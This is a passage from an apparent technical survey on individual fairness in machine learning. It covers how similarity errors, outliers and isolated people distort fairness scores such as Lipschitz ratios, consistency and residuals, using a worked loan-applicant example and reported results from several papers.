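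FairExpand depends on its starting similarities even more than a method with complete information does, because each mistaken pair is a larger share of its similarity information. If an expert's 20 pairs all reflect the same prejudice, nothing else in the process can correct it.

### Training against errors in the similarities

The sensitivity measure of He and colleagues estimates how far predictions move when the similarities are slightly wrong. Their training method, Soul-A, tries to make that movement small. It is a contest between an attacker, who picks the most damaging errors $\Delta S$, and a defender, who adjusts the similarities from $S$ to $\tilde{S}$ so that even those errors do little:

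$$\min_{\tilde{S}} \; \max_{\Delta S} \; J(\tilde{S}, \Delta S) \quad \text{with} \quad |\Delta S_{ij}| \le \epsilon, \quad |\tilde{S}_{ij} - S_{ij}| \le \gamma.$$

$J$ is the estimated overall change in the predictions, $\epsilon$ limits each error, and $\gamma$ keeps the new similarities close to the original ones. The program alternates between improving the defender's similarities, the model's predictions and the attacker's errors. It gives the defender only a few steps instead of enforcing the limit $\gamma$ directly. Both sides can change only nonzero similarities, so Soul-A offers no protection if the original similarities leave out a pair.

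In the earlier example, two applicants had predictions of 0.30 and 0.70, and training with a similarity of $s$ left a gap of $0.4/(1+s)$ between them. At $s = 1$ the gap is 0.20, and a small error in $s$ changes it by about 0.10 times the error. If the defender raises $s$ to 1.5, the gap shrinks to 0.16 and the factor falls to about 0.064. The defender makes the predictions more stable by treating the applicants as more similar than the original metric does.

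He and colleagues measured sensitivity as the largest change in any prediction after they altered the similarities.

| Task | Without Soul-A | With Soul-A | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank on the protein network | 0.00078 | 0.0000026 | 99.7% |
| Classifying mushrooms | 0.0853 | 0.0813 | 4.7% |
| Classifying chemicals | 0.1467 | 0.1427 | 2.7% |
| Detecting room occupancy | 0.2532 | 0.2170 | 14.3% |

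Soul-A reduced PageRank's sensitivity by more than 99% on all five networks, under both Jaccard and cosine similarity. In the protein network, the largest change fell from three times the average PageRank score to about 1% of it. The quality of the top 50 places also stayed higher with Soul-A in most cases. On AstroPh with altered Jaccard similarities, it was 0.91 with Soul-A and 0.66 without.

The classification results don't support the paper's claim that the reductions are significant in every case. Errors in the similarities could still change a prediction about room occupancy by 22 percentage points. Soul-A also made the graph score for the room data 5% worse, and 14% worse when the similarities had errors.

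There is no proof that the defender in Soul-A finds the best similarities, and $J$ is an estimate that becomes unreliable for large errors. Soul-A also has a different aim from fairness under a set of metrics. The attacker's options form a set of plausible similarities, but Soul-A requires only that the predictions stay much the same across that set. A model that ignored the similarities completely would be perfectly stable, however unfairly it treated people. The method therefore still relies on the starting similarities being roughly right.

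Maity addresses a related problem in audits, where small changes can alter who counts as a person's neighbour. Maity proposes a remedy that draws on trimmed averages, which leave out the most extreme values, so that a few changed neighbours affect the result less.

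## What an outlier is and how it distorts each score

Maity's remedy limits the damage when a few of a person's neighbours change, but some people have no close neighbours. Suppose a fourth applicant, D, joins the three in the loan example.

| Applicant | Income | Years at address | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30,000 | 2 | 0.30 |
| B | £31,000 | 10 | 0.70 |
| C | £38,000 | 2 | 0.35 |
| D | £300,000 | 40 | 0.95 |

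With income in thousands, A, B and C are at most 10.63 apart, while D is at least 264 from each of them. Most auditors would call D an outlier, but they might also use the word for several other things.

### Four things that get called outliers

From here on, "outlier" means a person whose features lie far from everyone else's under the chosen metric. D is an outlier in this sense, but that doesn't imply that D is treated wrongly, since a prediction of 0.95 may be reasonable for someone who earns ten times as much as A.

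B's features are ordinary, but B's prediction is out of line with the neighbours' predictions. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, measure this with a residual, the gap between a person's prediction and a weighted average of the predictions nearby:

$$r_i = \Big| f(x_i) - \sum_j P_{ij} \, f(x_j) \Big|$$

The weights $P_{ij}$ add up to 1 and are larger for closer neighbours. With equal weights on A and C, B's residual is |0.70 − 0.325| = 0.375. Of the four, only an out-of-line prediction directly suggests unfair treatment, because people who are comparable under the metric got a different result. Even so, it is only a reason to look more closely, since B has spent ten years at one address and the others two, and the lender may be able to show that this matters.

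Two people can have an extreme Lipschitz ratio even if neither is unusual. If two applicants are 0.001 apart and get predictions of 0.50 and 0.52, their ratio is 20. That breaks the Lipschitz condition for any constant below 20, though few applicants would object to a difference of two percentage points.

Finally, D's record might be wrong. Perhaps D earns £30,000 and a clerk typed an extra zero. An applicant whose income lost a zero in the same way might be refused a loan and would have a real grievance, but the remedy is to correct the record, since the model may be treating the recorded figures consistently. Mistakes and gaps can also hide an outlier. Zhao and Ng, for example, fill some missing values with the median. If a very rich applicant's income were missing, this would give them a middling income and neighbours who may be nothing like them.

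Like the consistency score, residuals can miss neighbours whose differences from the person cancel out in the average. They can also identify the wrong person as the outlier. In an example from Zhao and Ng, someone at 0.5 has neighbours at 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. That person's residual is 0.167, although the third neighbour is the one who differs from the rest.

Which people count as outliers can also depend on the score. Zhao and Ng compared their residual with a consistency measure from Waller and colleagues, which counts how many of a person's nearest neighbours get the same yes-or-no decision as that person. They ranked people by each measure and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For an ordinary model and five neighbours, the correlation was 0.26 on the Adult income data and −0.04 on COMPAS. Both measures improved when Zhao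 and Ng trained models to be more consistent, so the measures matched much better when comparing models than when ranking people.

Some groups are more likely than others to contain outliers. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) notes that detection programs look for statistically rare records, so they tend to pick out members of small groups. Biased measurement can also produce extreme values. The paper's examples include arrest counts, which may be too high for African Americans because of racial disparities in policing. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a set of face images in which African Americans made up less than 15% of the people but many of the outliers. The researchers suspect two other causes: irrelevant features that vary a lot, such as hat styles, and labeling errors, such as a row of faces wrongly tagged as male.

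A group's size matters less when there are more features. Suppose a group has a region of the feature space to itself and its members are spread 100 times as thinly as everyone else. With two features, their nearest neighbours are typically 10 times as far away as other people's, but with ten features the ratio is only about 1.6, because everyone's neighbours are fairly distant.

### The metric decides who is an outlier

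Whether D is an outlier depends on the metric. If distance means the difference in people's estimated chances of repaying, D may be very close to a teacher on a modest salary who has never missed a payment.

Under cosine distance, which compares only proportions, the outlier among the four applicants becomes B, who has the most years at an address per £1,000 of income. With income in thousands, B is 0.016 from the nearest applicant, D, while D is 0.002 from A.

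D also looks less unusual after standardisation, because the average and standard deviation include D's own income. The standard deviation of the four incomes is about £115,700, which puts D only 1.7 standard deviations above the average. A common rule flags anyone more than three standard deviations from the average, but it cannot flag anyone in a group of four.

Whether D is an outlier depends as much on other people's records as on D's own. At a private bank, D might have hundreds of close neighbours. Zhao and Ng warn that a residual depends on the reference population and can change while the person's prediction stays the same. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, give the example of an algorithm trained on criminal cases from the United States. Cases from the United Kingdom look like exceptions when compared with that data.

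### What one outlier does to the scores

Adding D changes the fairness scores in different directions, although the model treats A, B and C exactly as before.

| Fairness score | Without D | With D | The model now looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score, one neighbour | 0.833 | 0.725 | Less fair |
| Largest Lipschitz ratio, income in thousands | 0.0496 | 0.0496 | The same |
| Largest Lipschitz ratio, features rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 1.90 | Less fair |
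| Average residual in a graph with radius 15 | 0.25 | 0.19 | Fairer |

The consistency score requires a neighbour for D, however far away. The nearest is C, who is 264.7 away and earns £262,000 less. Their predictions differ by 0.60, so the four gaps are 0.05, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.60. The average gap is 0.275, which gives a score of 0.725. More than half of the measured inconsistency comes from comparing D with C, even though the two aren't similar.

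If the model had given D the same 0.35 as C, the score would have risen to 0.875. A lender could therefore improve its consistency score by treating each unusual applicant like the nearest other applicant, even when that makes little sense.

Using more neighbours may not help, even when several people share the same rare features. If the lender had four applicants like D and used five neighbours, each of the four would be compared with the three others like them and two much less similar applicants. The score would give all five neighbours the same weight.

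The link between D and C is also quite stable, which could mislead an auditor into treating the two as comparable. C is closer to D than B is by 5.9, whereas A's nearest neighbour is closer than its second nearest by only 0.06. Under the rule that Maity proved, D's neighbour stays the same as long as income errors are below about £1,480. Maity also proposes a measure called audit volatility, the average change in a person's score when the auditor repeatedly disturbs the records at random. D's volatility would be zero under small disturbances, because D's neighbour would never change.

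Maity's rule depends on the largest error in anyone's record, so one large error can remove the guarantee for everyone. If D's true income is £30,000, D's record is 270 away from its correct position. The rule would then require a margin of more than 1,080, which none of the four applicants has. The error's actual effect is much smaller. Correcting D's income while keeping the prediction at 0.95 changes only D's neighbour, from C to B, and raises the consistency score from 0.725 to 0.813.

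The largest Lipschitz ratio behaves differently because it divides by the distance. With income in thousands, D is so far from the others that no pair including D has a ratio above 0.0024. A and B still have the largest ratio, so D doesn't change this score.

Rescaling changes this. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value of each feature and divides by the range, so that every feature runs from 0 to 1. Without D, incomes span £8,000 and years at an address span 8. A and B are then 1.008 apart, and their ratio is 0.40/1.008 = 0.40. With D, incomes span £270,000 and years span 38, which squeezes the other three applicants into one corner:

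$$d(A, B) = \sqrt{(1/270)^2 + (8/38)^2} = 0.211, \qquad \frac{0.40}{0.211} = 1.90$$

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues count a ratio of at most 1 as fair. By that rule, adding D makes a passing model fail, even though D isn't part of the pair that fails. Gower's distance divides by the same ranges, so it has the same weakness. Standardising is only slightly better here, since adding D raises the largest ratio from 0.19 to 0.78.

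In a similarity graph that joins people no more than 15 apart, A, B and C are all neighbours and D is an isolated node. With a plain average over neighbours, the residuals of A, B and C are 0.225, 0.375 and 0.15, which average 0.25. D has no neighbours and so counts as perfectly consistent, with a residual of zero, which lowers the average over all four people to 0.19. The lender could keep improving this score by attracting more applicants who have no neighbours in the graph.

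Some of these effects are smaller in a large dataset. Among 1,000 applicants, one outlier can move the consistency score or the average residual by only about 0.001, so both depend on the share of outliers. An outlier's effect through min-max scaling doesn't shrink, because a single extreme income sets the range however many people there are.

### How little the Lipschitz condition asks for a distant person

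D has little effect on the Lipschitz condition and gets little protection from it. With $L = 0.05$ and income in thousands, D's chance of approval may differ from C's by up to $0.05 \times 264.7 = 13.2$. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so this is no limit at all. The model would pass whether the lender approved D for certain, refused D for certain or tossed a coin.

The condition places no limit on the treatment of anyone at least $1/L$ away from everyone else, a distance of 20 in this case. The protection weakens gradually before that point. Someone whose nearest neighbour is 2 away can get a prediction at most 0.10 higher or lower than that neighbour's, but at a distance of 12 the limit is 0.60.

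D differs from the others in ways that matter for a loan, which justifies treating D differently but not arbitrarily. Both of D's recorded features probably make repayment more likely, yet the condition would allow the lender to refuse D and approve everyone else. This is because a distance measures how much D differs from the others, but not whether the difference makes D more or less likely to repay.

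### Large ratios come from people who are close together

Extreme Lipschitz ratios are mostly a problem when distances are very small. Olson and colleagues calculated the largest ratio for networks they had trained to be individually fair, once with the estimated metric and once with the true one.

| Dataset | Largest ratio, estimated metric | Largest ratio, true metric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
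| Employment | 7.38 | 6.45 | 14% |
| Moving house | 1.39 | 1.54 | 10% |
| Credit card default | 2.47 | 0.95 | 160% |
| Diabetes | 2.42 | 2.52 | 4% |
| Violent crime | 6.20 | 5.89 | 5% |

On the artificial datasets, the ratios ranged from 2.2 to 26.7 and differed by up to 48% between the two metrics. For credit card default, the network would fail a limit of 1 under the estimated metric but pass it under the true one.

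Olson and colleagues give two reasons, neither of which involves people with rare features. First, the score is a maximum over pairs, so chance variation in a single pair can determine it, and even 120 people form 7,140 pairs. Second, the distance is in the denominator, so a tiny error in the metric can multiply the ratio of a very close pair but would make no visible difference to a pair that is 5 apart.

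The largest ratio also did not match the error-based score from their main comparison. The employment network had the largest ratio of the five but showed no unfairness by the error-based score. The crime network, the only one clearly unfair by that score, had a slightly smaller ratio. An auditor who finds a large ratio should therefore check which pair produced it and how far apart the two predictions are before drawing any conclusion.

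### Isolated nodes and the distance threshold

Zhao and Ng give the most detailed figures on people without comparators. They standardise the features, remove the directions in which groups such as men and women differ on average, and join people who are at most $\tau$ apart, with $\tau = 5$ in their main experiments. A neighbour at distance $d$ has a weight proportional to $e^{-0.001 d^2}$. This factor is 0.975 at a distance of 5, so their weighted average is close to an unweighted one.

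Everyone also counts as their own neighbour, because otherwise the average would be undefined for isolated nodes. An isolated person is therefore compared only with themselves, and the residual is zero by construction. Zhao and Ng stress that this zero isn't evidence of fairness, because the graph contains no meaningful comparison for that person.

The same rule lowers the residuals of people with few neighbours. With equal weights and $m$ neighbours, the residual is $m/(m+1)$ times the gap between the person's prediction and the neighbours' average. This is 98% of the gap for someone with 50 neighbours, but only half for someone with one. If two people have the same gap, the one with fewer neighbours will therefore look more consistent.

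This matters much more often in some datasets than in others. The table gives the share of isolated people in the test data at $\tau = 5$. Where it gives two figures, Zhao and Ng used two kinds of model.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Medical charges | 0% |
| Employee Salary | Salary | 0.20% |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 0.28% |
| Adult | High income | 1.49% |
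| ROSSI | Arrest after release from prison | 1.15% or 4.00% |
| FLCHAIN | Death | 9.21% |
| WHAS | Death after a heart attack | 25% or 27% |

Isolated people hardly change the average on most of these datasets, but they change it a lot on WHAS. If a quarter of the patients have a residual of zero because nobody is near them, an average of 0.30 over all patients means an average of 0.40 among those who do have someone near them.

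Raising the threshold reduces the number of isolated people. Zhao and Ng tried thresholds that joined between 5% and 25% of all pairs in the training data.

| Share of pairs joined | Adult: threshold | Adult: isolated | WHAS: threshold | WHAS: isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 2.94% | 2.45 | 10.00% |
| 10% | 5.60 | 1.68% | 2.80 | 7.50% |
| 15% | 6.03 | 1.14% | 3.04 | 6.75% |
| 20% | 6.39 | 0.78% | 3.23 | 3.75% |
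| 25% | 6.75 | 0.44% | 3.41 | 3.00% |

The first row shows how unevenly comparators are spread. If the graph includes all of the roughly 27,900 people in the Adult training data, the average person has about 1,400 comparators at the lowest threshold, while about 820 people have none. Raising the threshold enough to give those 820 people comparators would match them with people unlike them and make the ordinary person's comparison group very large.

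A wider threshold also makes each comparison less meaningful. On Adult, the average residual in the test data rose from 0.152 to 0.223 between the first row and the last. The isolated people who gained neighbours account for little of this rise because they are fewer than 3% of the total. Most of it probably comes from comparing everyone with people who are less like them. Zhao and Ng therefore treat the rise as a change in the scale of comparison, not as a sign that the score is unstable.

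The threshold also affected accuracy, because the same kind of graph served as a fairness penalty in training. Balanced accuracy on Adult fell only from 75.7% to 74.9%. On WHAS, the share of patient pairs that the model ranked in the right order fell from 72% to 68%. On the salary data, nobody was isolated at any of the five thresholds, so widening the threshold did not improve coverage, and it raised the typical error by 24%.

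The isolation rates in the two tables are hard to reconcile. A threshold of 5 isolated a quarter of the WHAS patients in the test data, although a threshold of 3.41 isolated only 3% in the training data. The test set is much smaller, so its members have fewer potential neighbours, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Adult's test set is also smaller, yet it had fewer isolated people than the training data at similar thresholds. It isn't safe to assume that a threshold chosen on one set of people will give the same coverage on another.

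### What fairness owes a person without comparators

All of these scores judge a decision by comparing people. D resembles no other applicant, so if the lender refused D a loan, any argument about whether the refusal was fair would need a basis other than comparison.

One candidate is individual justice, the idea that people deserve to be assessed on their own qualities and circumstances instead of on a generalisation about others. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) traces it to another remark of Aristotle's, that general rules can't settle every question about human behaviour. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

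Individual fairness sounds like the same idea, but Binns argues that it contradicts that idea. An individually fair model gives the same result to everyone with the same features, and it bases that result on what happened to earlier people who had those features. Binns therefore sees individual fairness as a kind of group fairness with very small groups, each made up of the people at one point in the space that the metric defines.

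On this view D belongs to a group of one, but that doesn't give D an individual assessment. The model still predicts by generalising, and if it was trained on applicants like A, B and C, it generalises from people D doesn't resemble. Individual justice would require somebody to look at D's case afresh, perhaps using information outside the model's inputs. Binns mentions this as one reason for keeping a human involved in automated decisions, but admits that individual justice is deeply impractical for anyone who wants to replace human decision-makers with algorithms.

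Cen and Raghavan propose a less demanding requirement, a right to be an exception, under which a decision-maker may not simply presume that a data-driven rule suits a particular person. The decision-maker may harm someone only when confident enough that the person isn't an exception, and greater harm requires greater confidence. They compare this to the US Supreme Court's 1976 ruling against mandatory death sentences, which required courts to consider each offender's character and record.

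The right doesn't depend on proving a mistake. A defendant who stays in jail because a judge denied bail can never show that they would have come to court, but we can still ask whether the judge had good enough grounds at the time. We can ask the same about a decision on an applicant with no comparators, so the right can help where a fairness score can't. It entitles people to a decision made with enough care, though not necessarily a favourable one.

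Collecting more information about a person can leave fewer similar people to compare them with. Cen and Raghavan imagine a medical algorithm that bases its prediction on similar earlier patients. If it uses each patient's height and weight at every age instead of only the current ones, fewer earlier patients will be similar. With 10,000 patients and ten yes-or-no features that each split them evenly and independently, about ten patients share any given record. With 14 features, the average is less than one. Cen and Raghavan therefore require a decision-maker to consider the uncertainty that remains, as well as how much information the rule uses.

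An exception in their sense need not be an outlier. Having too few similar people in the data is only one of the four causes they list. The others are a model that is too simple, a change in the population, and relevant facts missing from the records. They illustrate missing facts with a computer science department that considers only graduate applicants' undergraduate subject and grades. It may reject a strong applicant who studied something else but then worked in the field. On paper this applicant resembles many others whom the department also rejects, so the residual is zero and the consistency score shows no problem. D, by contrast, may not be an exception if very rich people with settled lives repay their loans as the model predicts.

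Cen and Raghavan also explain why exceptions to automated rules deserve attention. People make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one employer overlooks may impress another. If many employers use the same algorithm, it may reject the same person every time. Repeated rejection could be worse for an outlier than any single unfair decision, and a fairness score calculated for one employer wouldn't show it.

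The right is easiest to apply when it is clear which decision does the harm. Cen and Raghavan say that a decision-maker who is too uncertain should choose the less harmful option, which in a bail hearing usually means release. In lending, a refusal can cost someone a home, but so can a loan they cannot repay. The lender also needs an honest estimate of its own uncertainty, and it has the least evidence for one when it has never lent to anyone like the applicant.

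## Ways of limiting the effect of outliers, and who bears the cost

To keep a few unusual people from determining a fairness score, an auditor can leave out the most extreme comparisons, give distant people less weight, report separately on people who don't have anyone similar to compare them with, or delete outliers from the data. Most of these methods make the score more stable by giving some people less influence on it, so it matters which people are affected.

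### Leaving out the most extreme pairs

Instead of the largest Lipschitz ratio, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the 0.99 quantile, the value that 99% of the ratios don't exceed:

$$Q_{0.99} \left\{ \frac{|f(x_i) - f(x_j)|}{d(x_i, x_j)} : x_i \ne x_j \right\}$$

This makes the score more stable when the top ratios come from nearly identical people. It doesn't help when an outlier stretches the scale, as the very high income did in the four-applicant example, because the outlier raises all the other applicants' ratios, not only the top 1%.

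The one percent of pairs that the quantile ignores can include every comparison involving a few people. Each of $n$ people belongs to $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, a share of $2/n$. With 200 applicants there are 19,900 pairs, and the quantile ignores 199 of them, which is exactly the number that involve any single applicant. With 1,000 applicants, the ignored pairs could include every comparison that involves any of five people.

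The problem is larger if only nearby people are comparable. If each of the 1,000 applicants is comparable to 50 others, there are 25,000 comparable pairs. The quantile can exclude 4,995 pairs, about a fifth as many. Large ratios mostly come from people who are close together, so many of the excluded pairs would probably be comparable.

Rothblum and Yona build a similar allowance into the definition of fairness. They call a model approximately metric-fair if, for two people drawn at random from the population,

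$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - f(x')| > d(x, x') + \gamma\,\big] \le \alpha.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a small slack and $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that may break the condition. The quantile score is the highest ratio left after ignoring a fixed share of pairs, whereas this definition sets a limit on differences in treatment and restricts the share of pairs that may exceed it. If pairs with identical records are excluded, a model whose 0.99 quantile is at most 1 meets the definition on that dataset with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0$.

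Rothblum and Yona relax strict fairness for a stronger reason than stability, which is that strict fairness in a training sample doesn't always carry over to the population. A model can treat everyone in the sample fairly and still discriminate against a small group that the sample happens to miss. They prove that approximate fairness does carry over, up to a small error, if the sample is large enough and the model comes from a suitably simple class.

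They also show that strict fairness can make an easy task practically impossible. In their construction, one recorded feature predicts the outcome perfectly. One metric puts everyone far apart, which allows perfect predictions. Another puts each person at distance zero from a counterpart with the opposite outcome. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no fast program can tell these metrics apart. A fast program that must never break the fairness condition therefore has to make predictions that would also be fair under the second metric, and these are hardly better than guesses. The approximate version allows fast and accurate learning here, because the hidden matches make up a tiny share of all pairs.

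The definition guarantees nothing to any single person, as Rothblum and Yona acknowledge, but it does limit how many people a model can treat badly. If more than a share $a$ of people each had violations with more than a share $b$ of the population, a random pair would break the condition with probability above $a \times b$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, at most 10% of people can therefore have violations with more than 10% of the population, and at most 2% with more than half of it. In a population of 100,000, the model could still treat 2,000 people unfairly compared with most others. A group that makes up 0.5% of the population may get no protection. Larger groups get some, even if nobody listed them in advance, whereas metric multifairness can't protect unlisted groups.

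Rothblum and Yona's estimate of the share of violations can't show whether the same people are affected repeatedly, because each person in the sample appears in only one pair. They pair people this way to keep the comparisons statistically independent. To find out more, an auditor could calculate the share of each person's comparisons that break the condition, and publish the highest of these shares next to the overall figure.

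For training, Rothblum and Yona limit the average excess over the permitted difference, which makes the problem much easier to solve. If the average excess is at most 0.001, then at most 1% of pairs can exceed their limit by more than 0.1. This version accounts for the size of each violation, but here too the average can be low even when one person is treated badly.

### Comparing only people who are close together

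Petersen and colleagues limit the comparisons by distance. In the local form of their condition, as Zhao and Ng present it, the limit applies only within a threshold $\tau$:

$$|f(x_i) - f(x_j)| \le L \, d(x_i, x_j) \quad \text{whenever} \quad d(x_i, x_j) \le \tau.$$

Extreme outliers lose no protection under the local condition, because the ordinary condition already allows any difference in treatment at distances of $1/L$ or more. People whose distance from others is between $\tau$ and $1/L$ do lose protection. With $L = 0.02$ and $\tau = 15$, the ordinary condition lets the chances of two applicants who are 16 apart differ by at most 0.32, while the local condition sets no limit.

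The local condition only constrains predictions for pairs of people within a distance $\tau$ of each other. Where people are close together, this limit hardly matters, because a chain of people, each within $\tau$ of the next, still restricts how quickly predictions can change from one end to the other. But no such chain connects a group to everyone else if the gap between them is wider than $\tau$. A lender could refuse everyone in that group, approve everyone outside it and still satisfy the local condition.

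Even local comparisons can have substantial drawbacks when every pair counts. Zhao and Ng trained salary-prediction models with two kinds of penalty, one on pairs of neighbours (the graph score) and one on residuals.

| Penalty | Strength | Typical error in salary | Average gap between neighbours (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,252 | 0.083 |
| Residuals | 0.3 | 5,097 | 0.074 |
| Residuals | 1 | 5,586 | 0.063 |
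| Pairs | 0.1 | 10,749 | 0.033 |

The penalty on pairs made neighbours' predictions much more alike but doubled the error, even at the weakest setting above zero. The penalty on residuals had a smaller effect on similarity but raised the error far less. The two penalties' strength settings aren't comparable, and a weaker penalty on pairs might have balanced similarity and accuracy better. The contrast also depends on the data, since the penalty on pairs barely reduced accuracy for predictions of death in the FLCHAIN dataset.

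Limiting residuals is easier than enforcing the local condition because it is a weaker requirement. Zhao and Ng prove that if the local condition holds, no residual can exceed $L\tau$, which is 0.30 in the example above. The reverse isn't true, because differences from several neighbours can cancel out.

### Weighting comparisons by similarity

Weights avoid the sharp cut-off of a threshold. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, use them in a score for recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or videos. Their score, PUF, compares how well the system serves each pair of users and weights the difference by how similar the users are:

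$$\text{PUF} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{u < v} \text{sim}(u, v) \, |S(u) - S(v)|$$

There are $m$ users, and $S(u)$ measures how good $u$'s recommendations are, for example as the share of the top ten that $u$ likes. The similarity between two users runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the items they have chosen in the past. A lower score on the formula above is better. That formula counts each pair of users once, while the version printed in the paper counts each pair twice. Counting twice would give a score of 2 for two identical users with opposite results, although the paper puts the maximum at 1.

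Suppose two users with a similarity of 0.8 like 60% and 20% of their recommendations. A third user has unusual tastes, with a similarity of 0.05 to each of the others, and likes none of the recommendations. The weighted differences are 0.32, 0.03 and 0.01, so PUF is 0.12. If the third user also liked 60%, PUF would be 0.113, so the score barely changes whether the system serves or ignores the person with unusual tastes.

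Rampisela and colleagues regard this as correct, because very different users can't expect similar results. They compared PUF with existing scores on four datasets and seven recommenders. In one test, they gave every user good recommendations, then replaced them with irrelevant ones for another 10% of users at each step. PUF rose until about half the users had bad recommendations and then fell, as a measure of inequality should. An older score, which compares the recommended items without accounting for whether users like them, hardly changed.

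Most users in real data have little in common, however, which pushes PUF towards zero. On QK-video, a dataset of shared videos, no recommender scored above 0.0003. The recommender with the best score found a relevant item for only 4% of users, while another found one for 12%. Even when the researchers gave the largest differences in quality to the most similar users, PUF stayed below 0.2, because few users in that test were very similar.

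Such a low number could easily mislead a reader who takes zero to mean fair. Dividing by the total similarity instead of the number of pairs would turn the score into a weighted average. If every pair had a similarity of 0.01 and a difference of 0.5, PUF would be 0.005 and the weighted average would be 0.5. The researchers instead rescale the similarities to run from 0 to 1 within each dataset. One pair of nearly identical users can then set the top of the scale and shrink every other pair's similarity, much as one high income shrank the distances between the other loan applicants.

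The weights also changed the ranking of recommenders less than one might expect. Of the existing scores, the standard deviation of recommendation quality agreed most with PUF, even though it ignores similarity.

### Counting the people below a threshold

Weights and trimming change how an average comes about, but an average can still hide the people who do worst. Waller and colleagues proposed two alternatives in 2025 that start from individuals. For each person, let $c_i$ be the share of the $k$ nearest neighbours who get the same yes-or-no decision. The proportional consistency score (PCS) is the share of people for whom $c_i$ reaches a threshold $\delta$. The balanced conditioned consistency (BCC) adds up $c_i$ for those people only and divides by everyone:

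$$\text{PCS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \delta], \qquad \text{BCC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i c_i \, \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \delta]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Here are three imaginary models for ten people, with five neighbours and $\delta = 0.5$:

| Values of $c_i$ | Average | PCS | BCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
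| Eight at 1.0, two at 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Six at 1.0, two at 0.6, two at 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

All three models have the same average, but PCS shows that the second and third each treat two people differently from most of their neighbours. BCC is less helpful here because it counts anyone below the threshold as zero, however far below they are. It rates the second model above the third, although the second model treats its two worst-off people differently from all of their neighbours.

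Zhao and Ng calculated these scores for their own models. On the Adult income data, the ordinary model's PCS was 0.914, so about 800 of the 9,290 people in the test data were below the threshold. Subtracting BCC from the overall average and dividing by the share of people below the threshold gives this group's average $c_i$, which was 0.25. This means that about three quarters of a typical member's neighbours got the opposite decision. With the strongest fairness penalty, the group shrank to about 410 people. On COMPAS, it shrank from 139 people to 10, but the model's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.62. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, and guessing would score 0.5.

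The number of people who fall below the threshold doesn't show which groups they belong to. Suppose 50 of a lender's 1,000 applicants fall below it, and 40 of those 50 belong to a minority of 100. Then 40% of the minority is affected but only 1.1% of everyone else, and PCS is 0.95, the same as if the 50 were spread evenly. Ben-David and colleagues adapt scores of individual unfairness to show how harm is distributed between groups, so two imperfect models can be compared by whom each one harms. Their approach also keeps the evidence for each harmed individual, which that person could use to contest the decision.

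### Reporting how many people have comparators

These scores still assign neighbours to everyone, including people who have no good ones. Zhao and Ng's residuals have the opposite problem, since an isolated node scores zero automatically. Their remedy is to report coverage, the share of people with at least one comparator, and to calculate a separate violation rate for those people. With $r_i$ as a person's residual, $\epsilon$ as the largest acceptable residual and $C$ as the set of covered people, the covered-only rate is

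$$\text{VR}_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \mathbb{1}[\,|r_i| > \epsilon\,].$$

Zhao and Ng publish coverage but not the violation rate among covered people. Readers can calculate that rate by dividing the ordinary violation rate by coverage, because isolated people never count as violations. On Adult, where coverage is 98.5%, one of their models had an ordinary violation rate of 18.1%, which becomes 18.4% among covered people. On WHAS, at least a quarter of the patients are isolated, so the ordinary rate can never exceed 75%, however erratic the predictions are.

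An auditor needs to publish the distance threshold along with these two figures, because it affects both. For single decisions, Zhao and Ng suggest comparing each new person with a fixed reference population. A large reference population would leave fewer people isolated, but an old one might not represent current applicants well.

Coverage also helps explain some odd cases that Zhao and Ng report, in which their residual and Waller and colleagues' measure give conflicting results for the same person.

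| Dataset | Prediction | Neighbours with the same decision | Position of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.9999 | 5 of 5 | Top 0.3% |
| COMPAS | 0.9613 | 5 of 5 | Top 0.2% |
| Adult | 0.0383 | 0 of 5 | Bottom 0.01% |
| COMPAS | 0.2842 | 2 of 5 | Bottom 0.14% |

Zhao and Ng attribute the first two cases to the difference between decisions and probabilities. All five neighbours can get a yes even if their predictions are well below 0.9999. The size of the neighbourhood probably matters too, since the residual on Adult typically compares a person with hundreds of others instead of five.

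For the last two cases, they suggest that predictions can be close together but on opposite sides of the cut-off for a yes. That seems unlikely for a prediction of 0.0383, which is far from the usual cut-off of 0.5. Isolation is a more likely explanation. On Adult, 1.49% of people are isolated and have a residual of zero, so anyone in the bottom 0.01% must also have a residual of zero. The same reasoning applies to COMPAS, where 0.28% are isolated. Both people are therefore probably outliers. They are among the most consistently treated people in the data by the residual, and inconsistently treated by the other measure, but they have no close neighbours to justify either result.

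### Giving large deviations more weight

Trimming ignores the largest deviations. Zhao and Ng also propose a training penalty that does the reverse:

$$\Omega^{(p)} = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i|^p \right)^{2/p}$$

With $p = 2$ this is the average squared residual. As $p$ grows, the largest residuals count for more, and in the limit only the largest one matters. If nine people have residuals of 0.1 and one has a residual of 0.9, that one person accounts for half of the sum when $p = 1$, 90% when $p = 2$ and 99.9% when $p = 4$.

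Zhao and Ng tested the idea on salaries, using the square root of this formula and a smooth approximation of the maximum. They counted residuals above 0.05 as violations. The test data contained 2,000 people.

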